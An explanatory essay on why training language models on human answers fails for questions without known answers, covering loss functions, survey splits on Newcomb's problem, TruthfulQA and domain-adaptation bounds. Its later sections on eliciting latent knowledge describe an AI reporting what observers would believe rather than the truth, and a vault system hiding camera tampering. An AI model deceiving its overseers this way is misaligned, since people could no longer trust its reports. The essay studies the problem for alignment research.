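# Why training on human answers fails for questions without labels, and what has been proposed instead

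## What it means to train a model on human answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to answer questions partly by copying answers that people have written. Developers collect questions, pay people to answer them, and adjust the model until it gives those answers a high probability. This works well when people answer reliably and users later ask similar questions. It works poorly when nobody can supply a correct answer, most clearly on open philosophical questions. For example, utilitarianism is, roughly, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Nobody knows whether it is true, so nobody can write down the correct answer for a model to copy.

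Practical questions can raise the same difficulty as philosophical ones. In a talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, listed some questions he would like machine learning to help with: whether to have a particular medical procedure, which charitable causes to support, and what risks come with deploying a new AI system. Each requires weighing values or evidence in a way that no answer key covers.

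### From continuing text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers split a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a probability for each token from the tokens before it, and the token that actually comes next serves as the correct answer. In *The New Associationism*, a draft paper on what AI implies about human learning, Rothschild (2026) counts this as a form of supervised learning, which means learning from inputs paired with correct outputs. The outputs are already in the text, so nobody has to write them for training.

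Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. Instead of answering, a base model might add the same question about Germany, as if it were continuing a list of quiz questions. It may well represent the fact that Paris is the French capital, but it has no particular tendency to answer.

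Supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to answer questions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines it as further optimisation of a pretrained model on a curated set of input–output pairs. Here the inputs are questions and the outputs are answers. After training on enough pairs, the model replies "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The answer paired with a training question is called its label, and it may be wrong. The correct answer is called the ground truth, whether or not anyone knows it or has recorded it.

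One way to get the pairs is to have people write them, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains to beginners. OpenAI mostly did this for InstructGPT in 2022, with about 10,000 examples by Lambert's count. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used about a million, and other language models wrote most of them. Lambert reports that strong models now produce better training answers than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The term "human answers" is therefore no longer entirely literal. But if no person can tell whether an answer is right, having a stronger model write it doesn't resolve that uncertainty, because the label is only as good as that model's answer.

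### The loss on one short answer

To adjust a model, developers need a number that measures how badly it is doing. This number is the loss. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the standard one, which for a single question and its label comes to:

$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\log p(y_1 \mid x) - \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

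Here x is the question and y is the label, a sequence of tokens y₁ to y_T. Each p is the probability that the model, with its current parameters, assigns to a token given the question and the label's earlier tokens. The logarithm is natural. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of this loss over question–answer pairs from a distribution D.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the label is "Paris." That makes three tokens: the word, the full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. The sum below uses invented but reasonable probabilities.

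| Label token | Probability before training | −ln | Probability after training | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| end marker | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| **Loss** | | **5.30** | | **0.18** |

Before training, the model gives the whole label a probability of 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.005, so the loss is −ln 0.005 ≈ 5.30. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every label token a probability of 1. Developers leave the question's tokens out of the loss because they want the model to produce answers rather than predict what users will ask.

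The name "cross-entropy loss" comes from a second way of writing the same quantity. At each position, the target distribution q puts probability 1 on the label's token and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy between q and the prediction p is −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v. Because q(v) is 0 for every token except the label's, the sum reduces to −log p of the label's token.

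Gradient descent then changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss. At its output, the model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. For "Paris" the slope is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so training pushes its score up strongly. Another possible first token, with probability 0.30, has a slope of 0.30 − 0 = 0.30, so training pushes its score down moderately.

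Ground truth affects training only through the labeller's choice of tokens. Had the labeller written "Lyon", the same steps would have raised the probability of "Lyon" just as efficiently. And if the model leaned towards "It is Paris", the loss would penalise the first token for differing from the labeller's, even though the answer is correct.

### The same-distribution assumption

A developer cares about the questions users will ask in the future, most of which are not in the training set. Training on labelled pairs relies on the assumption that these future questions, with their correct answers, come from the same distribution D as the labelled pairs.

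With that assumption, the developer can easily estimate the model's loss on future questions by setting some labelled pairs aside, training on the rest, and computing the average loss on the reserved pairs. If the reserved pairs and the future questions are independent draws from D, this estimate is unbiased. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the loss on a single pair divided by the square root of the number of reserved pairs, so with 10,000 reserved pairs it is a hundredth of that standard deviation.

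Without this assumption, the estimate is not justified. Suppose the labelled pairs cover geography and school arithmetic, and a user asks whether a lobster can suffer. This question is out-of-distribution, meaning that the labelled set does not represent questions of its kind. The model might still answer it sensibly, because pretraining covers far more topics than fine-tuning does, and Lambert describes models that also follow instructions on tasks outside their fine-tuning data. But a low loss on geography and arithmetic is no evidence of how well the model answers the lobster question. The developer can't measure the loss on such questions either, because computing a loss requires labels.

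Practitioners handle this by training on prompts that resemble the tasks they have in mind, which are the best prompts according to one of Lambert's rules for fine-tuning. That is sound advice for a customer-service model, but developers cannot fully follow it for questions without known answers. They can collect questions that resemble the target, but they lack the labels.

### Imitation, preferences and automatic checks

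Supervised fine-tuning on human answers is a form of imitation learning, an older family of methods in which a system learns how to act in a given situation by copying demonstrations. For example, a robot arm can learn from recordings of a person moving it. For a language model, the situation is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstration is the label.

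Imitation learning has a known weakness that also comes from a mismatch between distributions. The model is trained to continue text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues its own text, and one odd token can lead it into a passage unlike anything in the demonstrations, where further mistakes become more likely. Lambert cites a classic bound showing that, with an error rate of ε per step on the demonstrator's path, the total error over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². The square appears if every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. With ε = 0.001 and L = 100, the expected number of bad steps is then at most about 5, against 0.1 if mistakes did not compound. Lambert cautions that for language models the bound is an analogy, not a guarantee. In the standard remedy, the learner acts and an expert says at each point what it should have done, which requires an expert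 who knows the right action.

Two other methods reduce the need for written answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score replies. It estimates the probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores, so a lead of 2 points corresponds to about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model to produce replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In one of Lambert's examples, the model sums a set of primes and a program compares its final answer with 77. In the other, the model writes a short piece of code and a program runs it against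 a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one.

Fine-tuning on human answers requires a person who can write a good answer. RLHF requires only a person who can tell which of two answers is better, and a verifiable reward requires only a program that can check whether an answer is correct. With RLHF or verifiable rewards, a model can learn to give answers that no person wrote, whereas fine-tuning on human answers trains it to imitate the ones people did write. RLHF still rewards what raters prefer, and Lambert calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

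### Why a label may be missing

Often a question has no label because nobody has paid for one. Any fluent reader with enough time could say which of a million customer complaints concern a refund. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference judgement in 2026 at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, so 100,000 of them cost between about $100,000 and a million dollars or more. Some labels require a study as well as an annotator's time. If nobody has investigated whether a given chemical causes cancer, a labeller can't look up the answer, but toxicologists broadly agree on how to find out. Stuhlmüller observes that the results of a charitable intervention may take ten years or more to appear, and that people may then still disagree on whether they are good.

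Open mathematical problems lack labels for a different reason, which is that nobody has solved them. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are spaced, has no known proof or refutation, and hiring more labellers would not produce one. A bare "yes" from a model would be worthless, but mathematicians could check a proof line by line, and a program could check one written in a formal language. Factoring large numbers is also hard to do and easy to check. No known method is practical for finding the two large primes behind a 600-digit product on an ordinary computer, but a single multiplication tests a proposed pair. A model can't learn to solve such problems by imitation because there are no human answers to copy. Training with a verifiable reward can still work if the model sometimes produces a correct answer for the check to reward.

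With utilitarianism, we lack both the answer and a way to check it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions conceptual. It roughly defines them as questions that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. Its examples include ethics, free will and whether GPT-5 is conscious. It does not count the Riemann hypothesis or whether a chemical is carcinogenic as conceptual questions.

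The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died is as inaccessible as any truth in ethics, but it fails the definition's second condition because no amount of debate would help us find it. Cooper and colleagues give an example of what progress looks like. Someone objects that utilitarianism breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite. If its defender has proposed it only for finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about utilitarianism itself. The definition refers only to accessible ground truth, so it leaves open whether moral questions have true answers that are out of reach or no true answers at all.

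Many practical questions have both a conceptual part and a part that proof or measurement can settle. In voting theory, proof can settle whether a set of axioms is consistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question. Stuhlmüller's running example is whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. The answer depends on complication rates, which somebody could measure, and on a judgement about how much a small risk to one's sight should count.

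Developers can easily overlook the lack of ground truth for conceptual questions because they can always buy labels. If a developer paid a thousand people to say whether utilitarianism is true, it would get a thousand answers, and the loss would fall as usual when a model was trained on them. But the developer would be no closer to knowing whether utilitarianism is true. More money can provide the missing ground truth for refund complaints and, given time, for the chemical. It is harder to determine how far labels on questions people can answer improve a model's answers to questions they cannot, and what could serve as a training signal where labels do not help.

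## What a model learns when human answers are wrong or disagree

If a developer trains a model on a thousand people's verdicts about utilitarianism, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer in the same proportion as those people did, whether or not utilitarianism is true. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, is a good example to work through because a large survey has recorded how philosophers divide over it.

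### What the loss rewards

In Newcomb's problem, you face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

One-boxers point out that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave rich. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case.

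David Bourget and David Chalmers put the problem to academic philosophers in their 2020 PhilPapers survey, and 1,071 answered. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online discussion of the data, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% towards taking two. The remaining 30% or so gave another response, such as being undecided.

Suppose a developer collects one answer from each of these philosophers and trains a model on them. For simplicity, treat each answer as a single token. Write q(a) for the share of philosophers who gave answer a, and p(a) for the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is then:

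$$L(p) = -\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)$$

To find the p that makes this smallest, we need only one fact about logarithms: log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(a)/q(a) gives:

$$\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \;\le\; \sum_a q(a)\left(\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-1\right) = \sum_a p(a)-\sum_a q(a) = 0$$

Therefore L(p) is never lower than −Σ q(a) log q(a), and it reaches that value only if p(a) = q(a) for every answer. The best possible model by this measure gives each answer exactly as often as the philosophers did. The table compares it with three other models.

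| Model | One box | Two boxes | Other | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the survey | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Gives all three equal probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Confident in two boxes | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.87 |
| Confident in one box | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.10 |

This calculation doesn't depend on which solution to Newcomb's problem is correct. Whether that is one-boxing or two-boxing, a model that favours the correct answer with 90% confidence has a much higher loss than one that copies the survey, and further training would pull it back towards the survey's proportions.

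A model that copies the split among philosophers on Newcomb's problem is useful for learning what philosophers think. But if users ask which choice is rational, and the model draws its answers from the learned probabilities, it will recommend one box to 31% of them and two boxes to 39%.

The proportions also depend on whom the developer asks. Among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, who specialise in problems of this kind, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. A reader's comment on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists 17 groups in which one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing. Virtue ethicists, for instance, favoured one box by 112 to 100. A model that can tell from context who is speaking could learn each group's split, but the loss does not depend on which group is more reliable.

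### When a vote beats the voters

Developers can change the proportions in which a model gives its learned answers by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers. In the usual definition, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.1, the 39% for two boxes becomes about 85%, and near zero the model nearly always recommends two boxes, the most common answer among the people it learned from.

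A majority vote can be more accurate than any of the labellers who cast it. Suppose three labellers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right on 70% of them, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. If each labeller is right on only 40%, the majority is right on 35.2%, which is worse than a single labeller. Adding labellers strengthens both effects. With five, the majority is right on 83.7% of the questions if each labeller is right on 70%, and on 31.7% if each is right on 40%.

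The gain from voting depends on how independent the labellers' mistakes are. If three labellers are each right on 70% of the questions and all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right on 70%. Even when their mistakes are independent, the majority can be less accurate than the best labeller. For example, three labellers who are right on 90%, 70% and 50% of the questions produce a majority that is right on 80%.

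When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right one even if most voters are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert had the correct version of only 20% of the facts and a randomly altered version of the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a small 2019 language model, GPT-2, on the experts' writing. With 100 experts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, because about 20 experts agreed on the truth about any given fact while the others gave many different wrong answers. When the model instead sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

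Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect using chess games played by real people. They trained separate models on games from the website Lichess by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to continue written records of games without being given the rules, a view of the board or any indication of which moves were good. The researchers then estimated each model's rating by having it play Stockfish, a chess program, at three strength settings.

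At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then blunder. Other weak players in that position are likely to do something else, so the blunder is rarely the most common move, and a model at low temperature rarely plays it.

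The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same relation does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, they found less variety in the moves of the stronger group. They could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

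In their theory, such gains are possible only under certain conditions. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score equals the average of its demonstrators' scores, so it can't exceed the best demonstrator's score. A low temperature produces a gain only if the most common answer scores better than the best demonstrator does. The proofs also assume that the model will face the same kinds of questions its demonstrators answered, so they don't cover questions unlike the labelled ones. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

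Philosophers' disagreements probably don't meet these conditions. One-boxers and two-boxers have mostly considered the same two arguments and found different ones convincing, which does not look like scattered errors around a common answer. Philosophy also has no counterpart to Stockfish, so if a vote among philosophers selected the right answer to Newcomb's problem, nobody could confirm it.

### Copied misconceptions

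Shared mistakes are common on ordinary factual questions too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a superstition or popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the text the model learned from. They contrast it with a failure to learn, such as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Better prediction of human text should reduce mistakes in arithmetic but make a model more likely to repeat what people say about mirrors.

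The 2021 results fitted this account. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant who answered 250 of them with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model scored 17% lower than one 60 times smaller.

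Lin and colleagues might also have selected for oddly phrased questions, because they had tested many of their questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. To check whether phrasing explained the result, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on the altered questions, which suggests that phrasing was not the main cause.

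Imitation can also produce a false answer when the people being copied were right. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for the closest supermarket, and it placed one at the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That answer may be true for some Americans, but it was false for the researchers, who were in Oxford.

These results no longer describe the strongest models. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's team, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a version that offers one true and one false answer. Larger models no longer scored worse than smaller ones, even among base models. Chat models still did substantially better than base models of similar general ability, and the team took this as a sign that later training, such as RLHF, makes models more truthful.

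The multiple-choice scores should be read with some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true answers look different from the false ones. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The January 2025 update introduced the two-answer version to reduce this problem. Models score similarly on both versions, which suggests that their earlier scores did not depend much on the flaw.

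Small models can still do poorly when they have to write their own answers. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), another language model rated 70% of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers as truthful.

*MRI-Eval* (2026), which tested current frontier models, includes ten questions about misconceptions in the physics of magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered nine correctly. Ten questions are too few for any statistical conclusion. But those three models missed the same question, as did Llama 3.3 70B, so a majority vote among the five models would have got it wrong.

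Developers can correct misconceptions about mirrors because someone already knows the right answer. Every question in TruthfulQA has a source supporting its true answers, so a rater can check the source and reward the model for disagreeing with popular opinion. We have no comparable source for whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Progress on TruthfulQA therefore shows that models can avoid common errors that people can identify, but it is much weaker evidence about errors nobody has identified yet.

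### Would better demonstrators be enough?

An obvious response is to train models to imitate experts. Evans and colleagues proposed giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers and discussions by scientists, and adding notes on whether particular claims are true. For philosophy, a developer could also pay the best philosophers to write answers and explain their reasoning.

Training on good philosophers' answers would help. Many people who first meet Newcomb's problem misread it, for example by supposing that the predictor can change the contents of the box after they choose. A good philosopher would avoid that mistake, state both arguments accurately and know the standard objections to each. A model trained on such answers would probably be a better guide to the debate than one trained on a random sample of the internet, and it would make fewer of the elementary errors that keep people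 from reaching the difficult part of a question.

The developer would first have to decide who the best philosophers are. Decision theorists seem a natural choice for Newcomb's problem, and copying them would move the model from 39% to 73% in favour of two boxes. Yet *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* describes them as "astonishingly wrong" about it. Decision theorists may agree because they understand the problem better than other philosophers do, or because the field attracts and trains people who already find the case for two-boxing persuasive. The survey can't separate these explanations, and the developer couldn't choose philosophers for giving the right answer without already knowing it.

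Abreu and colleagues give a condition that makes the difficulty precise. They consider a model that learns from two experts, a and b, who write about different subjects. If the model is to outperform both by relying on each in the right place, the following must hold:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here r is an expert's average score on question x, and g is the probability that an answer to x in the training data came from that expert. The condition is that, on the whole, people who write more about a question are also better at answering it. This is reasonable for law, because lawyers comment on legal questions more often than other people and usually answer them better. For Newcomb's problem, we can measure g by counting who publishes on it, but we can't measure r without knowing the answer.

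Even if the developer picked the right people, those people would still share some mistakes. Careful philosophers make fewer careless errors, so the errors they still make are more likely to be shared, and voting can't remove shared errors. Similarly, the 1500-rated chess players were better demonstrators than the 1000-rated players but left the model less to gain from a vote. Philosophers' judgements may also have systematic biases, which a model would learn. Aristotle was among the best philosophers of his time and defended slavery, so a model trained on the best answers available in fourth-century Athens could easily have learned to defend it too.

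Evans and colleagues raise the related problem that people have trouble judging statements they could not have produced themselves, including sophisticated new ideas in philosophy. This matters because both imitation and RLHF rely on people as the source of ground truth. One proposal they discuss is to train many AI evaluators independently, each to imitate human evaluators, and combine their verdicts. This should cancel biases peculiar to one evaluator, but not biases common to all of them. Evans and colleagues say it is unclear how far such a group could exceed human ability.

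Experts' expressions of doubt are also poor training targets. Evans and colleagues note that a language model learns to say "I don't know" where human writers said it, even though the model and the writers know different things. For example, a philosopher who has never studied Newcomb's problem might reasonably be undecided about it, but a model that has read thousands of papers on the problem would be copying doubt that came from the philosopher's lack of reading.

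This argument is limited to models that copy people's answers to a question. A model might instead learn to copy the steps by which good philosophers reason, such as raising an objection, drawing a distinction, or giving up a premise. It could then take many more steps than any philosopher has time for and reach a conclusion that none of them has reached. The chess theory doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a model faces the same conditions in use as in training, and a much longer chain of reasoning would break that assumption. For the same reason, the theory gives no assurance that the conclusion would be correct. For example, a philosopher's habit of dismissing a certain kind of objection might do little harm in a ten-page paper but a great deal over ten thousand pages.

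## Why labelled questions do not settle the answers to others

Suppose a developer trains a model only on questions that people can answer reliably, so that nearly all the labels are correct. The developer hopes the model will learn to answer truthfully and keep doing so when the questions become too hard for people. But the labels also fit the rule of giving whatever answer the labellers would give. The two rules produce the same answers on easy questions but different answers on questions the labellers would get wrong.

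A label settles the answer to only one question. Ten further yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and all of them are consistent with any training set that omits those ten questions. A trained model still gives particular answers because its design, pretraining and fine-tuning make some rules easier for it to learn than others, a tendency called inductive bias. If a model trained on questions people can answer also gives true answers to questions they can't, that is largely because of its inductive bias.

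### Twenty wrong labels in a thousand

A few wrong labels are enough to make the problem worse. If 20 of 1,000 labelled yes-or-no questions have the wrong label because the labellers share a misconception, a model that always answers truthfully matches 980 labels. A human simulator, which answers as its labellers would even when it has information that they are wrong, matches all 1,000.

If each model puts the same probability on its top answer to every question, the truthful model does best with a probability of 0.98, which gives a total loss of −980 ln 0.98 − 20 ln 0.02 ≈ 98. At the same confidence, the human simulator has a total loss of −1,000 ln 0.98 ≈ 20, which approaches zero as its confidence increases. Training therefore favours the simulator, even though 98% of the labels are correct.

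This result depends on the mistakes following a pattern. If the labellers had clicked the wrong button 20 times at random, a model could memorise those slips, but information about the labellers wouldn't help it predict slips on new questions. A shared misconception is predictable, and it will also affect the labels on any questions the developer sets aside as a test, so the simulator will score higher on the test too.

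If the developer found and corrected the 20 mistakes, both models would match all 1,000 labels. The simulator would lose its advantage, but the truthful model wouldn't gain one. To favour the truthful model, the developer needs questions that the labellers would get wrong but someone else can answer correctly.

### Information that people cannot check

In 2020, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "inaccessible information" to facts that a model may represent but that people have no straightforward way to get from it. He counts information as accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things people can check would also report it correctly. For example, people can check a model's prediction of what a person will say next by comparing it with what the person says. To predict well, the model may have to represent what the person is thinking, but nobody can check a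 report of the person's thoughts, and training the model to predict words doesn't teach it to give one.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions very accurately. They can check each prediction by looking at the sky. But if the model's success depends on something like a law of gravity, they can't learn that law from accurate predictions alone.

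A developer could try to find out what Alice is thinking by rewarding answers that are correct where people can check them and plausible and consistent where they can't. Christiano worries that a model could earn this reward by predicting which answer the developer would find most convincing. This may be easier to learn than honest reporting, because the model already predicts what people will say and would only have to apply that ability to the developer. Honest reporting would require extra machinery to translate the model's representation of Alice into words. A weak model that tried to predict the developer's reactions might do so badly and score lower than an honest one, but a strong model would score at least as high.

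### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops this argument using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering.

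The developer therefore adds a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People label only cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator takes the system's own representation of what is happening in the room and converts it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

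If the thief has left a convincing fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. In the labelled cases they always agree, so their losses are identical and the labels do not favour either one.

One way to distinguish a reporter that answers truthfully from one that imitates human observers is to improve the labels. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could discover. An operator who wants to fool the observers finds three of them and exploits one. The observers check three others and conclude that nothing is wrong. If the operator writes the label, it will be correct, but a reporter that imitates the observers will give the wrong answer.

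But the reporter could match the operator's label by imitating an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. The developer could also use AI assistants to improve the operator's understanding, or try imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for the background knowledge that would most improve people's predictions. Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter could still imitate the best-informed people available. It would then fail when the vault's system exploited something that even those people didn't understand, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors.

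### Why simplicity could favour either rule

When two rules fit the labels equally well, a developer can add a penalty that favours the simpler one. At first this seems to help the direct translator, because it needs only a way to find each human concept, such as "diamond", in the system's representation, whereas the human simulator needs a model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate and how they draw conclusions from a video.

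Christiano and colleagues object that the translator can grow without any obvious limit. If the system represents the room as solid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents only atoms, the translator needs a longer definition, and if it represents only physical fields, a longer one still. The human simulator stays the same size because people's understanding hasn't changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator always needs 10 million parameters, while the translator needs 2 million for a small system and 50 million for a large one. The same penalty would then favour the translator in the small system and the simulator in the large one. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't very realistic, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

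Penalising computation time is more promising. To answer each question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would believe, while the direct translator can reuse work the system has already done to predict the video. However, the penalty helps only if simulating human reasoning takes a lot of computation on the training cases. It might take little in easy cases, which are the ones people can label. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could give the translator a large enough advantage.

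Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding a reporter whose answers vary more when the system's internal state changes. A human simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the video, then answering as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary with the internal state but would have no connection to what had happened to the diamond.

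These objections show that honest answers aren't guaranteed, not that they are unlikely. Christiano and colleagues reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, however improbable. They also consider only plain facts that the system clearly represents. Utilitarianism is a harder case. To predict what people write about it, a model must represent their opinions, but it isn't obvious that the model must also represent whether utilitarianism is true. The direct translator might therefore have no answer to report, even though the human simulator could answer from the represented opinions.

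### A bound on the error, term by term

Learning theory offers a formal version of the problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a learner that has labels for one kind of question, the source, and has to answer another kind, the target. They consider yes-or-no questions and a class H of rules that the learner could adopt. For any rule h in H, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples of questions:

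$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda$$

The left side is the share of target questions that h gets wrong, which is what the developer wants to know. The right side has four terms.

| Term | What it measures | What the developer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_S(h) | How often h is wrong on source questions | Labelled source questions |
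| ½ d̂ | How differently pairs of rules can disagree on the two kinds of question | Unlabelled questions of both kinds |
| Square-root term | Uncertainty from having only m unlabelled questions of each kind | The sample size m and the flexibility v of the class H |
| λ | The lowest combined error, source plus target, of any single rule in H | Labels for both kinds of question |

To find d̂, we compare how often each pair of rules in H disagrees on source questions with how often it disagrees on target questions. d̂ is twice the largest difference. This doesn't require labels, because we can see that two rules disagree without knowing which is right. The flexibility v is the VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which H contains a different rule to match each possible set of answers.

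Leaving sampling error aside, the proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error, and write dis(h, h*) for how often h and h* disagree:

$$\begin{aligned}\varepsilon_T(h)&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\text{dis}_T(h,h^*)\\&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\text{dis}_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}\\&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}\end{aligned}$$

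The first line holds because h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. The second replaces their disagreement on target questions with their disagreement on source questions, since the two differ by at most half of d. The third holds because two rules can disagree on a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong. The errors of h* on source and target questions add up to λ, which gives the bound.

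Suppose a developer measures a source error of 0.02, a divergence term of 0.10 and a sampling term of 0.03, for a total of 0.15. With these same measurements, the model gets at most 20% of the target questions wrong if λ is 0.05, but the bound rises to 75%, which is worse than guessing, if λ is 0.60.

Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, because it includes the error of h* on target questions. *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation* (2021) says λ is usually intractable to compute for this reason. In practice, researchers often assume that it is small. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) has a similar term in its bound. It says "we cannot control or estimate it", so it assumes the term is low and neglects it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a way to estimate λ when some target labels are available. This could help with a new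 kind of spam email, since a person can label a few messages, but for utilitarianism the developer doesn't have even a few labels known to be correct.

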